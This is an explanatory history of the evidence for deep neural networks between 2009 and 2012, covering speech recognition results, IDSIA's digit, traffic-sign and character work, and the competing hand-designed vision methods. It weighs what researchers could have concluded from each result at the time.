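On voice search, pretraining made no difference with one hidden layer but improved results by 1.3 points with two. Dahl and colleagues did not train deeper networks without it, but they expected it to become more important as layers were added. On Switchboard, it helped less in deeper networks, removing nearly two points of word error with two or three hidden layers but only 0.3 points with seven. A seven-layer network trained by ordinary backpropagation from random weights would still have beaten the Gaussian system by about six points. Adding layers one at a time and briefly training each new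 version on the labels worked slightly better than pretraining with RBMs.

Seide and colleagues thought that RBM pretraining lost its value in deeper networks because its approximation errors built up from layer to layer. Deng and colleagues concluded in 2013 that when labelled data is plentiful, pretraining mainly gives the weights a sensible size, which simpler methods can also do. Their conclusion agrees with what Glorot and Bengio had found on images, but it does not explain why the gap on Switchboard was widest at two or three layers.

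Another voice search experiment compared the value of labelled and unlabelled speech. According to Hinton and colleagues, doubling the recordings used for pretraining raised accuracy only from 69.6% to 69.8%, while adding the extra 24 hours, with transcripts, to the fine-tuning data raised it to 71.7%. By the end of 2011, the speech results were better evidence for large, deep networks trained on labelled data than for pretraining, which had revived interest in them.

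### Did the advantage grow with more data?

In the main results of 2009 to 2011, the advantage of neural networks over the standard method seemed to grow with the amount of training speech. The networks made about 6% fewer errors on TIMIT, with roughly three hours of speech, 16% fewer on voice search, with 24 hours, and 33% fewer on Switchboard, with 309 hours. If more data did increase the advantage, networks were likely to take over, because data sets were growing everywhere.

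But the first step in this pattern had little to do with data. *Summary and Future Directions* reports that a network of the TIMIT type, with outputs that ignored context, made 37.3% errors on the voice search test. The Gaussian system made 39.6% without discriminative training and 36.2% with it. The network made 6% fewer errors than the Gaussian system without discriminative training, the same margin as on TIMIT, but more than the system with it. The gain of 16% came from switching to senones.

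The size of the gain on Switchboard depends on which Gaussian system the network is compared with. Many good recognisers of the time processed a recording several times, adjusting to the speaker after each pass, but the system with the 27.4% error rate did not. On the development calls, adjusting to the speaker reduced the Gaussian system's word error rate from 23.6% to 20.4%, and the best network's only from 16.1% to 15.5%. With this adjustment, the network made 24% fewer word errors than the Gaussian system, instead of 32% fewer. This is still a large gain, but not much above the 16% on voice search.

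Results collected by Hinton and colleagues in 2012 break the pattern altogether.

| Task | Hours of training speech | Gaussian system's errors | Network's errors | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice search (Microsoft) | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% |
| Broadcast news (IBM) | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |
| Switchboard (Microsoft) | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% | 33% |
| YouTube (Google) | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |
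| Voice input (Google) | 5,870 | 16.0% | 12.3% | 23% |

The broadcast news and YouTube systems had speaker-adapted baselines, which helps to explain their smaller gains. For voice input, the Gaussian system was trained on far more speech than the network, so that comparison probably understates the network's advantage. Because the baselines differ so much, the table cannot show whether the networks' advantage grew with more training data.

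A fair test would train both kinds of system on increasing amounts of the same recordings. IBM's work on broadcast news comes closest, because it is the only comparison here with both systems on the same task at two data sizes. IBM used a deep network to supply input features for a Gaussian system, rather than using it in a hybrid. The improvement over standard features fell from 7% with 50 hours of training data to 3% with 430.

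Microsoft's network, trained on 309 hours of speech and using a single pass, matched the 18.6% word error rate of the group's best Gaussian system, which had used 2,000 hours and several passes. This result supported the more modest claim that networks might get more out of the same recordings.

### What Microsoft announced

Microsoft made all of this public. Its research website published Chang's article shortly before Seide's group presented the Switchboard paper at Interspeech, a major speech conference, in Florence on 29 August 2011. The article called the work a breakthrough, gave the 18.5% error rate, explained the use of senones and graphics cards, and named the papers that gave the details.

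Yu presented the voice search results to company colleagues in Asia in October 2010, and Seide then joined the project. Training on Switchboard took about 20 days, and Seide tested the latest version of the network every few hours. Seide had hoped for a gain of 16 to 20%, but it passed 30%. Seide told Chang that "historically, there have been very few individual technologies" with such an effect.

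Seide also acknowledged in the article that the work was still research and that training on tens of thousands of hours remained a challenge. Training a network was hard to divide among many computers, whereas Gaussian mixtures could easily be trained on a cluster. An engineer or investor could have read all this in plain English, but would have had trouble distinguishing this breakthrough from the many others that companies announce.

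According to *Summary and Future Directions*, the voice search papers of 2010 and 2011 attracted little attention because hybrids had already lost to the standard method once and the data belonged to Microsoft. The Switchboard result then surprised many people, and a number of companies soon began to adopt the method. This is the Microsoft group's account of its own success, but Google's behaviour supports it, since its researchers were doing the kind of work people do when they plan to put a system into use. By late 2011 they had published ways to compute the network's outputs for one second of speech in about 0.2 seconds on a single processor core, where a simple program took nearly four seconds.

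### The first product, and the joint paper

In 2012 Microsoft put deep neural networks into its Audio Video Indexing Service. Knies, in *Deep-Neural-Network Speech Recognition Debuts*, described this as the first commercial release of speech recognition based on a deep network. The networks made 10 to 20% fewer errors than the best Gaussian systems and took about 30% less processing time. The Gaussian systems adapted to the speaker over several passes, so one would expect the reduction in errors to be below 33%.

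*Application Of Pretrained Deep Neural Networks To Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Jaitly and Nguyen, 2012) reported Google's results on voice search and YouTube. IBM improved the Switchboard network by training it on whole sequences, as Kingsbury had done with shallower hybrids in 2009. *Summary and Future Directions* gives the word error rate of IBM's network as 13.3%, on the same calls where Microsoft's network had reached 16.1%. The best Gaussian system, which used several passes and speaker adaptation, had an error rate of 14.5%. The error rate of IBM's network was therefore about 8% lower in relative terms, even though it needed only one pass and no adaptation.

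In November 2012, a month after the ImageNet result, Hinton and colleagues from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM published a joint review. Rival companies rarely publish their shared views on a method. The researchers reported that networks had beaten Gaussian mixtures on every large-vocabulary task they had tried, and they expected the gap to widen. They now thought most of the gain came from using neighbouring frames and senones.

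### Why a specialist should have paid attention

For someone who knew speech recognition, the Switchboard paper was probably the strongest early signal. Large, well-funded groups had been improving the standard method for decades, and networks had already failed to displace it once. The comparison changed only the scoring of frames, so a better language model or dictionary couldn't explain the result. The network approach had also carried over from two-word queries to long conversations without redesign. Even with speaker adaptation on both sides, it reduced errors by about a quarter. If networks were going to remain a minority interest, one would have expected more small gains on small tasks, like those on TIMIT.

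In 2011, a cautious specialist still had good reasons to doubt that neural networks would take over generally. Nearly all the evidence came from one collaboration between Toronto and Microsoft. The network was a component inside an HMM, and networks had a long history in speech, so success there did not imply that they would also overtake the standard methods in vision or language. But these were much weaker reasons to keep working only on Gaussian mixtures.

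An SVM researcher was less likely to see the best evidence, because the full papers on voice search and Switchboard went to speech conferences. The TIMIT papers appeared at NIPS and its workshops, where machine learning researchers could easily find them. Yu and colleagues brought a short version of the Switchboard work to ICML, another leading machine learning conference, in the summer of 2012, a few months before the ImageNet contest.

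## What did the digit and traffic-sign results of 2010 and 2011 show?

A team at IDSIA, the Swiss laboratory where Schmidhuber worked, used graphics cards to train neural networks on images. In March 2010 Cireşan and colleagues reported an error rate of 0.35% on the MNIST handwritten digits, the lowest published up to then, from a network that used no convolution or pretraining. In August 2011 the team won a traffic-sign recognition contest with a system that made fewer errors than the people who took the same test.

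### Plain backpropagation on deformed digits

Earlier failures had left it unclear whether backpropagation was unable to train deep networks or just needed more time than it had been given. Testing this on an ordinary processor would have taken weeks or months per network. Cireşan and colleagues trained five networks from small random weights on one GTX 280, the same model of gaming card used in the Stanford experiment.

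A network with 12 million weights could easily memorise MNIST's 60,000 training images. To prevent this, the team randomly deformed every image before each pass through the training set, so a network rarely trained on the same image twice. The program rotated or slanted each digit by a random angle of up to 15 degrees, or 7.5 degrees for 1s and 7s, which look alike. It also stretched or squeezed the digit's width and height by up to 15 or 20%.

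The last step was an elastic distortion, which Patrice Simard and others had introduced in 2003. The program gave every pixel a random shift, smoothed the shifts so that neighbouring pixels moved almost together, and scaled them up. The digit then looked as if the writer's hand had wobbled, but its label was still correct.

| Hidden layers | Weights (millions) | Training time (hours) | Test error |
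|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, 500 | 1.34 | 23.4 | 0.49% |
| 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 3.26 | 44.2 | 0.46% |
| 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 6.69 | 66.7 | 0.41% |
| 2,500, 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 12.11 | 114.5 | 0.35% |
| Nine layers of 1,000 | 8.86 | 107.7 | 0.44% |

The largest weight count can be checked from the layer sizes. The program enlarged each digit from 28 to 29 pixels square to give it a central pixel, so the network had 841 inputs. Its layers had 841 × 2,500 + 2,500 × 2,000 + 2,000 × 1,500 + 1,500 × 1,000 + 1,000 × 500 + 500 × 10 = 12,107,500 weights, which matches the table.

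Larger networks did better, but the table is weaker evidence about the effect of depth. The networks in the first four rows get wider as well as deeper, each row is a single training run, and the network with nine hidden layers made nine more errors than the one with five. Specialists were surprised that a network with nine hidden layers learned anything when training started from random weights.

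The starting weights probably helped. Cireşan and colleagues drew them from a range of ±0.05, close to the ±0.055 that Glorot and Bengio's rule gives for layers of 1,000 units. Their S-shaped curve also had a slope of 1.14 at its centre, which has about the same effect as widening the range to ±0.057. The signal therefore hardly shrank from layer to layer at the start of training, though they did not present these choices as a way to prevent shrinkage.

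The result mattered because such a simple method had matched more complicated ones. Its lead over the previous record was too small to mean much. The best earlier result, 0.39%, came from the pretrained CNN of LeCun's group, which made 39 errors to the new network's 35. Cireşan and colleagues called their result significantly better, but the difference can't have been statistically significant. Even if all 35 of their network's errors had been among the other's 39, the two would have differed on only four digits, and if they were equally accurate, all four would favor the same network one time in eight.

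*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) gave results that help to separate the effect of the network's size from that of the deformed images. Small networks with a single hidden layer of 800 units had an average error of 1.80% when trained on the original images and 0.69% when trained on deformed ones. The large network of 2010 had an error of 0.35%. Deforming the images therefore removed over a hundred errors, and using the larger network removed about 34 more.

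The deformations also built some knowledge of handwriting into the training, since someone had to decide which changes leave a digit the same. Comparing the 0.35% error rate with the deep belief network's 1.25% would be unfair, because that network was trained without such knowledge.

According to Cireşan and colleagues, the graphics card ran backpropagation 40 times as fast as the computer's processor. Without the card, training the largest network would have taken about six months. If better processor code had cut the card's advantage to tenfold, training without it would still have taken nearly seven weeks. They concluded that progress in hardware might matter more than progress in algorithms. Their experiment supports this fairly well, because backpropagation dated from the 1980s and elastic distortion was seven years old. Nobody had published a test of the two together on a network this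 large.

### A convolutional network on a graphics card

A plain network has to learn separately what a stroke looks like in each part of the image. In January 2011 the team moved to CNNs, which use the same filters everywhere. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011), in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, described a program that could train CNNs of many shapes on a graphics card. Earlier programs had kept parts of the network's design fixed to suit the hardware.

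Each filter's responses across the image form a grid called a map. A 7-by-7 filter fits into a 48-by-48 image in 42 positions along each side, so its map is 42 by 42. Filters in later layers take input from the same place in several maps, so they can respond to combinations, such as a vertical edge next to a curve.

Max-pooling then divides each map into small blocks and keeps only the largest value in each. If a block contains 0.1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the next layer receives 0.7. It would still receive 0.7 if that value moved by one pixel but stayed inside the block, so small shifts in the image often make no difference. LeCun's older CNNs pooled by averaging, which would give 0.325 here and weaken the one strong response. During backpropagation, the error signal goes only to the unit that supplied the maximum.

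All the filters in the convolutional layers started as random numbers, and backpropagation adjusted them using the labels. The team tested the program on MNIST, NORB and CIFAR-10. NORB consists of stereo images of toys. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs, each only 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as birds and planes.

| Benchmark | CNN's test error | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.35% | 0.35% (the team's plain network) |
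| NORB | 2.53% | 2.87% (another neural network) |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.51% | 20.40% (one layer of learned features) |

The NORB record depended partly on hand-designed features. With learned filters alone, the network had an average error of 7.86%, or 4.71% when the team also shifted the training images at random by up to 5%. Adding fixed filters that pick out contrast reduced the error to 2.53%, but individual runs ranged from 1.72% to 3.69%, so a single run could have missed the record. The team explained that networks learn NORB quickly but generalise badly because its training set has only five toys per class.

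On CIFAR-10, the fixed filters made the results worse, and the best network used only learned filters. Small random shifts again helped most, cutting the error from 28.87% to 20.26%. Using three times as many maps in each layer reduced the error to 19.51%, and using four times as many brought no further improvement. CIFAR-10 was the closest of the three benchmarks to ordinary photographs, and on it a CNN with eight hidden layers beat a single-layer method by less than one percentage point.

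The MNIST results gave some support for using deeper networks. After three epochs, a CNN with seven hidden layers had an error of 0.97%, compared with 1.58% for one with four hidden layers. Their final errors were almost the same, at 0.35% and 0.38%.

The card's speed also made new kinds of experiment possible. One epoch of the large NORB network took 35 minutes on the card and more than 35 hours on the processor. The team trained the best version 100 times to measure how much the starting weights mattered. At about five epochs per run, those 100 runs would take about 12 days on one card and two years on the processor.

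By January 2011, the team was claiming that such CNNs seemed to be the best trainable image recognisers given enough labelled images, and that they needed no pretraining. Both claims later proved right, although a lead of 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 was weak evidence for the first. Later that year, Ciresan, Meier and colleagues presented the same error rates in *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification* at IJCAI, a general artificial intelligence conference where an SVM researcher could easily have come across them.

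### What committees added

A committee averages the outputs of several networks. Suppose three networks are given an image of a 4. One gives "4" a probability of 0.45 and "9" a probability of 0.55, so it would be wrong. If the other two give "4" probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, the average is 0.65 and the committee is right. Averaging helps only if the networks tend to make different mistakes.

Networks that differ only in their starting weights make rather similar mistakes. Cireşan and colleagues found that training each network on a different version of the digits helped. They squeezed or stretched the digits to six standard widths, between 10 and 20 pixels, and trained one network on each version and a seventh on the originals. The table gives their results for small networks with one hidden layer.

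| How the seven networks differed | Average error | Committee's error |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 1.80% | 1.70% |
| Digit widths | 1.55% | 1.31% |
| Starting weights, with deformed images | 0.69% | 0.56% |
| Digit widths, with deformed images | 0.67% | 0.43% |

With deformed images and different widths, the committee made about a third fewer errors than its average member. Seven copies of the large 2010 network, trained the same way, had error rates of 0.35% to 0.52% individually and 0.31% together. This set another record, again with four fewer misclassified digits than the previous one.

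The last row of the table weakens the case for MNIST as evidence for depth. A committee of shallow networks made 43 errors, only eight more than the best deep network. By 2011 MNIST left almost no room to measure further improvement. The large committee made 31 errors, and its second choice was correct for 29 of them. Many of those digits were ambiguous even to the eye.

### The traffic-sign contest

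The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark was a better test, because outsiders ran it and kept the final images secret until the day of the competition. In *Man vs. Computer*, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues describe how they recorded about ten hours of daylight video while driving around Germany in 2010, then cut out 51,840 images of signs in 43 classes. The smallest signs were 15 pixels across, and many were dark, blurred or partly hidden.

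The organisers set aside half of the images for training and a quarter for testing in each of the contest's two stages. Each physical sign appears in 30 images, taken as the car approached it. The organisers kept all 30 in the same part of the data, so a program could not score well by recognising a particular sign it had seen in training.

Entrants could work from the images or from hand-designed features that the organisers supplied. The most useful of these features were histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record how strongly the edges in each small patch point in each direction.

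The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark published its training images on 1 December 2010 and the first test images on 19 January 2011. More than 20 teams took part in this three-day online stage. IDSIA won with 98.98% of the images classified correctly. LeCun's group in New York got 98.97%, a difference of one or two images. The best SVM, from Leuven, used HOG features and scored 97.88%, so it made about twice as many errors as either.

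The entry that won the first stage combined learned and hand-designed features. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark's *Results for IJCNN 2011 competition (1st stage)* lists nine entries from IDSIA, and the winning one averaged a CNN with a small network that used HOG features. The team's best CNN on its own scored 98.46%. The second-placed entry was better evidence for CNNs because it learned all its features from the images.

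LeCun (2011), in *Traffic sign recognition with multi-scale convolutional networks*, reported that a larger version of the network using greyscale images reached 99.17% after the stage had closed. With random features instead of learned ones, the score was 97.33%, only half a point below the best SVM, so much of the CNN's success came from its structure. Learning the features still removed more than half of the mistakes, cutting the error rate from 2.67% to about 1% or less.

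The online stage also had a flaw, which Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues described in *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark*. Teams saw their scores at once and could at first submit as often as they liked. A few submitted many small variations, in effect tuning their programs to the test images. In principle, a team could also have labelled the images by hand.

The final avoided these problems. It took place in August 2011 at the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks (IJCNN) in San Jose, where the organisers handed out the last quarter of the images during the session.

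IDSIA dropped the HOG network for the final and entered a committee of 25 CNNs. The team made four contrast-adjusted versions of the training images and trained five networks on each version and five on the originals. It also shifted, rotated and resized the images at random throughout training. Each network worked as follows:

1. The input is a colour image of 48 by 48 pixels. A layer of 7-by-7 filters turns it into 100 maps of 42 by 42, and max-pooling shrinks these to 21 by 21.
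2. A layer of 4-by-4 filters produces 150 maps of 18 by 18, which pooling reduces to 9 by 9.
3. Another layer of 4-by-4 filters produces 250 maps of 6 by 6, which pooling reduces to 3 by 3.
4. The 2,250 remaining numbers go to 300 ordinary units, and these feed 43 outputs, one for each class of sign.

If every map feeds every map in the next layer, each network has about 1.5 million weights. Training took roughly two hours per network, or 50 hours for the committee.

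The table shows the results of the final as Stallkamp and colleagues reported them, with the approximate number of errors on the 12,630 test images.

| Entrant | Method | Correct | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDSIA | Committee of 25 CNNs | 99.46% | 68 |
| Best human | – | 99.22% | 99 |
| Average human | – | 98.84% | 147 |
| LeCun's group | One CNN | 98.31% | 213 |
| CAOR | Random forest on HOG features | 96.14% | 488 |
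| Organisers | Linear classifier on HOG features | 95.68% | 546 |

A random forest is a large set of decision trees that vote, and this one had 500 trees. The committee made about a seventh as many errors as the forest and a third as many as LeCun's CNN. Neither gap is plausibly due to chance. The comparison between the two CNN teams is somewhat unequal, because averaging 25 networks would probably have helped LeCun's group too.

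An SVM researcher could have objected that the CNNs faced weak competition. No SVM appears in the published results of the final, and the contest was held at a neural network conference, so the best computer vision groups might have missed it. Still, the first stage had attracted several SVM entries, and CNNs from two separate laboratories took the top two places among the machine entries in both stages.

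### Did the networks really beat people?

The organisers measured human performance twice for the final. First, 32 people labelled about 400 images each by clicking one of 43 buttons, together covering the test set once. They saw each image in its original size, enlarged, and with extra contrast. Their average accuracy was 98.84%, but some people may have received harder images than others.

To get around this, the organisers gave eight people the same 500 images from an earlier part of the data and asked the best of them to label all 12,630 test images over several sessions. This person scored 99.22%. At an error rate of around 1%, each candidate would have made only about five mistakes on the 500 images, so the choice of the best human was partly luck.

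The committee classified about 30 more images correctly than this person did. The organisers checked the difference with McNemar's test, which considers only the images that exactly one of the two got wrong and calculates how often chance would split them so unevenly. The result was p = 0.014, or about once in 73 times.

That figure probably overstates the evidence. The test treats the images as independent, but the 12,630 images show only 421 different signs, with 30 images of each. A lead of 30 images therefore equals the number of images of a single sign, and one overexposed right-of-way sign accounted for more than 15% of the committee's errors. The lead over the average human, about 79 images, is harder to explain this way.

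The best human and the committee also failed on different signs. More than 70% of the human's errors were on speed-limit signs, usually in small images with blurred digits. Speed-limit signs make up about a third of the data. The accuracies for each type of sign imply that the human made about 71 errors on speed limits and the committee about 22. On all other signs, the human did better, with roughly 28 errors against 46. The human made no mistakes on signs more than 45 pixels across, while the committee still misread some blurred close-ups.

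So the network was better than people at reading tiny, blurred numbers, a real but narrow achievement. The contest also left out much of what makes the task hard for a machine, because someone had already found each sign and cropped the picture around it, while a car has to find signs in the whole scene. A human driver sees a sign from several distances and knows what kind of road it is on.

The linear classifier's 95.68% accuracy is a further reason for caution. It scores each class with a weighted sum of the HOG features, which is about as simple as a classifier can be. Traffic signs come in standard shapes and colours so that people can tell them apart quickly, which also makes them much easier to classify than photographs of animals or furniture. The linear classifier still made eight times as many errors as the committee, so the methods did differ in the last few per cent.

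### What could people know in August 2011?

Much of the comparison with humans came too late to count as an early signal. The August 2011 conference proceedings contained only the first-stage results, in which IDSIA scored 98.98% and 36 people averaged 98.81%, a difference of about 21 images. Some of the human errors were accidents. The test program moved on after every click, so a double-click could label the next image by mistake. Stallkamp and colleagues reasonably described the best programs as comparable to humans.

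Anyone at the conference could also have learned that IDSIA had won the final. *Man vs. Computer* reported the best human's score and the significance test. Its preprint dates from February 2012, and a journal published it that August.

Well-read people outside the field learned of the results even later. KDnuggets' *How Deep Learning Keeps Winning Competitions* (2012) includes an interview with Schmidhuber that cites a *New York Times* report on the contest, published in November 2012, after the ImageNet result. The *Times* report also merged the two human tests, giving 99.22% as the top score in a group of 32 people.

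### Chinese characters

IDSIA's CNNs also took first and second place in the 2011 ICDAR contest for offline Chinese characters, although no one on the team spoke Chinese, according to The Kurzweil Library's *How bio-inspired deep learning keeps winning competitions*, which carried the same interview with Schmidhuber as KDnuggets. As in the 2009 Arabic contest, the network needed no expert knowledge of the script.

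Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber gave more detail in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (February 2012). They trained a CNN on nearly 940,000 images of 3,755 characters. On characters from 60 new writers, its error rate was 6.5%, compared with 10.01% for the best earlier method, which used hand-designed features. One epoch took 3.4 hours on a graphics card, and the team estimated that the whole training would have taken more than a year on a CPU.

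This was a much larger task than traffic signs. It had almost as many training images as the ImageNet contest and nearly four times as many classes, though the images were small, clean and already cropped. By early 2012, it was clear that CNNs could handle about a million labelled images and thousands of classes.

### How close was this to the ImageNet network?

The networks that won the traffic-sign contest already had most of the ingredients of the ImageNet winner.

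| | IDSIA, traffic signs (2011) | SuperVision, ImageNet (2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Backpropagation from random weights | Backpropagation from random weights |
| Hardware | Graphics cards | Graphics cards |
| Pooling | Max-pooling | Max-pooling |
| Changes to training images | Shifts, rotations, resizing | Random crops, mirror images |
| Averaging | 25 networks | Several networks |
| Hidden units | S-shaped curve | Rectified linear units |
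| Dropout | No | Yes |
| Weights per network | About 1.5 million | 60 million |
| Labelled training images | About 39,000 | 1.2 million |
| Classes | 43 | 1,000 |

This overlap later contributed to a dispute over credit. Of the two missing techniques, only dropout was still unpublished in 2011. The other, the rectified linear unit, was already available, and LeCun's traffic-sign network used a related function. The networks differed much more in size, as the later one had 40 times as many weights and 30 times as many training images. The computing power and the ImageNet photographs already existed, so a specialist could have worked out in August 2011 that someone might soon try a CNN at that scale.

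It was hard to predict from these results how well neural networks would recognise objects in ordinary photographs. Digits, characters and road signs are flat, standardised symbols, and networks had been recognising symbols since the 1990s. A computer vision researcher could accept all of these results and still doubt that the method would recognise a dog in a cluttered garden. The best available evidence on photographs came from the CIFAR-10 dataset, where another group had already overtaken IDSIA's error rate of 19.51% with 18.50% by early 2012.

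In the same report of February 2012, Cireşan and colleagues cut the CIFAR-10 error to 11.21%. They used deeper networks, rotated and resized the training images as well as shifting them, and averaged the outputs of eight networks. Single networks trained on the original colours had an average error of 15.91%, so averaging explains only part of the gain. This was the first large lead for a deep CNN on small photographs of everyday objects, and it came eight months before the ImageNet result.

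## What evidence pointed the other way?

At the end of 2011, the best programs for recognising objects in ordinary photographs still used hand-designed features and SVMs. On small photographs, a simple method with one layer of features did about as well as the deep networks. Vision researchers therefore had good reason to stay with the standard approach.

### The ImageNet winners of 2010 and 2011

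Eleven teams entered the first ImageNet contest in 2010. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, a team from NEC Labs and two American universities won with a top-five error of 28.2%. The team described small patches of each photograph with two hand-designed features: SIFT, which records the directions of the edges in a patch, and local binary patterns, which record which pixels are brighter than their neighbours. It then converted these measurements into much longer codes and trained an SVM on the codes. Xerox's European research centre came second with 33.6%, and the median entry had an error of 58.3%.

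Only four teams entered the ImageNet competition in 2011. Xerox won with an error rate of 25.8%, nearly a quarter lower than its own the year before. The categories changed somewhat between the two contests, so the comparison is rough, but the standard approach seemed to be improving quickly.

The University of Amsterdam's 2011 system is a good example of that approach. It came second in classification, with 31.0%, and won a new contest for locating objects, which had only two entrants. For the second task it first proposed regions of the photograph that might contain an object of any kind. It then dealt with each region in five steps:

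1. Place small overlapping windows all over the region.
2. Describe each window with SIFT. The usual version divides the window into 4 by 4 cells and adds up the strength of the edges in eight directions in each cell, which gives 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers. Amsterdam used several colour versions.
3. Replace each description with the nearest of a few thousand typical ones, called visual words. The usual way to find these words is k-means clustering. It starts with random centres, assigns every description to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats.
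4. Count how often each word occurs, in the region as a whole and in smaller and smaller parts of it. With 4,000 words and 1 + 4 + 16 parts, this makes 84,000 counts.
5. Pass the counts to an SVM, which compares two images by adding up the smaller of each pair of values. If the word frequencies are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in one image and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 in the other, the similarity is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.7.

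Only the fifth step uses the labels. Experts fixed the second step in advance, and the third learns from unlabelled images. LeCun (2013) drew the mainstream system of 2006 to 2012 the same way, with a fixed stage, an unsupervised stage and a supervised stage.

Xerox replaced the counts with a richer code, the Fisher vector. Suppose a word has the value 5 on one measurement. One image has two patches near it, at 4 and 6, and another has two at 7. Both images have the same count, but the patches differ from the word by an average of 0 in the first and 2 in the second. A Fisher vector records this average difference and the spread for every word and every measurement. With a typical choice of 256 words and 64 measurements per patch, that gives 2 × 256 × 64 = 32,768 numbers per image.

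For 1.2 million images, these codes would fill about 157 gigabytes. Xerox cut each code into short pieces and, for each piece, stored only the number of the closest entry in a small table. If every eight numbers become one byte, the codes shrink to about 5 gigabytes. Xerox then needed only a linear SVM for each category.

Faster hardware did not obviously favour neural networks here either, since the Amsterdam team had trained its SVM on a graphics card.

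### PASCAL VOC

PASCAL VOC was the older contest for recognising and finding objects in cluttered photographs, with 20 categories such as cars, cats and chairs. Its leading classification systems used much the same pipeline as the ImageNet entries. For finding objects, the method to beat was the deformable part model of Pedro Felzenszwalb and colleagues. It slides a template made of HOG features over the image, along with smaller templates for parts of the object, and gives each position a score:

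score = match of whole object + Σ (match of part − penalty for displacement)

In a deformable part model, if a wheel matches its template with a strength of 0.9 but has 0.2 subtracted for being away from its expected place, it adds 0.7 to the score for "car". The parts aren't labeled in the training images, so training alternates between guessing where they are and adjusting an SVM to those guesses. Teams from Oxford and Tokyo still used this model to locate objects in the 2012 ImageNet contest.

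### Had anyone really tested deep networks on photographs?

Hand-designed features worked in the ImageNet contests of 2010 and 2011, but those contests hardly tested large deep networks, which first entered in 2012. The closest entry in 2010 was probably Hminmax, an MIT entry with an error of 54.4%. Its name suggests that it used HMAX, a model with several layers based on the visual cortex. HMAX does not train all its layers together by backpropagation, so this score is weak evidence about networks that do.

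Deep networks had done badly on older sets of photographs. In *Panel on Shape Representation*, slides from about 2008, LeCun conceded that feature learning had not worked as well for objects as for handwriting. The slides include results on Caltech-101, a set of photographs in 101 categories. People typically trained on at most 30 images from each category.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| CNN with two stages, trained on labels only | 20% |
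| One layer of learned filters, S-shaped curve | 16% |
| The same, absolute value instead of the curve | 51% |
| The same, with contrast adjustment before and after | 58% |
| CNN with two stages, filters learned without labels | 54% |
| Hand-designed filters | 59% |

Another speaker at the panel showed a method that got 73%. Anyone who judged CNNs by this benchmark would have dismissed them.

LeCun's explanation was a shortage of labelled images. According to the slides, CNNs trained on labels do very well at recognising objects when there are few classes and many examples. ImageNet had about 1,200 training images per category, about 40 times as many as Caltech-101 in its usual form. Even the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC had only 5,717 training images with every object marked, or about 680 examples per category. AIhub (2020) reports that LeCun has since given the same explanation for the 1990s,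 citing too little data as one reason neural network research shrank.

In the Caltech-101 table, replacing the S-shaped curve with the absolute value tripled the accuracy of the learned filters, so a poor choice of unit also explains part of the apparent failure of feature learning.

A doubter could still ask why two contests had passed without a CNN if more data was all that CNNs needed, since the ImageNet photographs had been available since 2010. In 2011, the only good public answer was the amount of computing they required.

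The 2012 result settled the matter for classification. The hand-designed systems had also stopped improving by then, with the best of them doing slightly worse in 2012 than Xerox had in 2011. When most teams switched to CNNs in 2013, Amsterdam's error fell from 29.6% to 14.3% and Oxford's from 27.0% to 15.2%. CNNs took longer to succeed at object detection. Amsterdam won the first ImageNet detection contest in 2013 with hand-designed colour features, and used a CNN only to rescore the results. The following year CNNs became the dominant method for detection, and the average precision of the best system nearly doubled.

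### One layer of k-means

Coates, Lee and Ng (2011) challenged deep networks in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*. Their method used k-means to learn a single layer of features, and it beat every previously published result on both CIFAR-10 and NORB. All three researchers had worked on deep learning, which made the result harder to dismiss.

The method works as follows on CIFAR-10:

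1. Cut random patches of 6 by 6 pixels from the training images. With three colours, each patch is 108 numbers.
2. Even out the brightness and contrast of each patch and then "whiten" the patches, which removes the correlations between their pixels. Neighbouring pixels are nearly always similar, and k-means does poorly unless this is corrected.
3. Run k-means to find up to 4,000 centres. Many of them turn out to look like short edges, much like the filters that RBMs and autoencoders learn.
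4. Take the patch at each of the 27 × 27 = 729 positions in an image and measure its distance to every centre. Each feature is the average of these distances minus the distance to its own centre, or zero if that is negative. With distances of 2, 3, 5 and 6, the average is 4 and the features are 2, 1, 0 and 0.
5. Add up each feature over the four quarters of the image, which gives 16,000 numbers, and train a linear SVM on them.

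The rule in the fourth step made the method nine points more accurate than ordinary k-means, which would record only the nearest centre, giving 1, 0, 0 and 0 in the example.

| Method | Layers of features | Correct on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| k-means, nearest centre only | 1 | 68.6% |
| Mean-covariance RBM | 3 | 71.0% |
| Sparse RBM | 1 | 72.4% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 1 | 73.4% |
| k-means, 1,600 centres | 1 | 77.9% |
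| Convolutional DBN | 2 | 78.9% |
| k-means, 4,000 centres | 1 | 79.6% |

On NORB, k-means got 97.21% of the images right, compared with 97.13% for the best deep network until then. The difference was about 19 images out of 24,300, so the two were effectively level. IDSIA's deep CNNs soon beat k-means on both benchmarks, but only narrowly.

Coates and colleagues traced their success to simple choices that other groups had treated as details. Accuracy rose with the number of features for every learning method they tried. Moving the patch by two pixels at a time instead of one lowered accuracy by at least three points, and moving it by four lowered it by at least five. A sparse RBM with a step of two was about as good as the crudest form of k-means with a step of one. Earlier groups had often used large steps and few features because their methods were slow, so some of the gains credited to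 clever algorithms or extra layers may have come from using more features.

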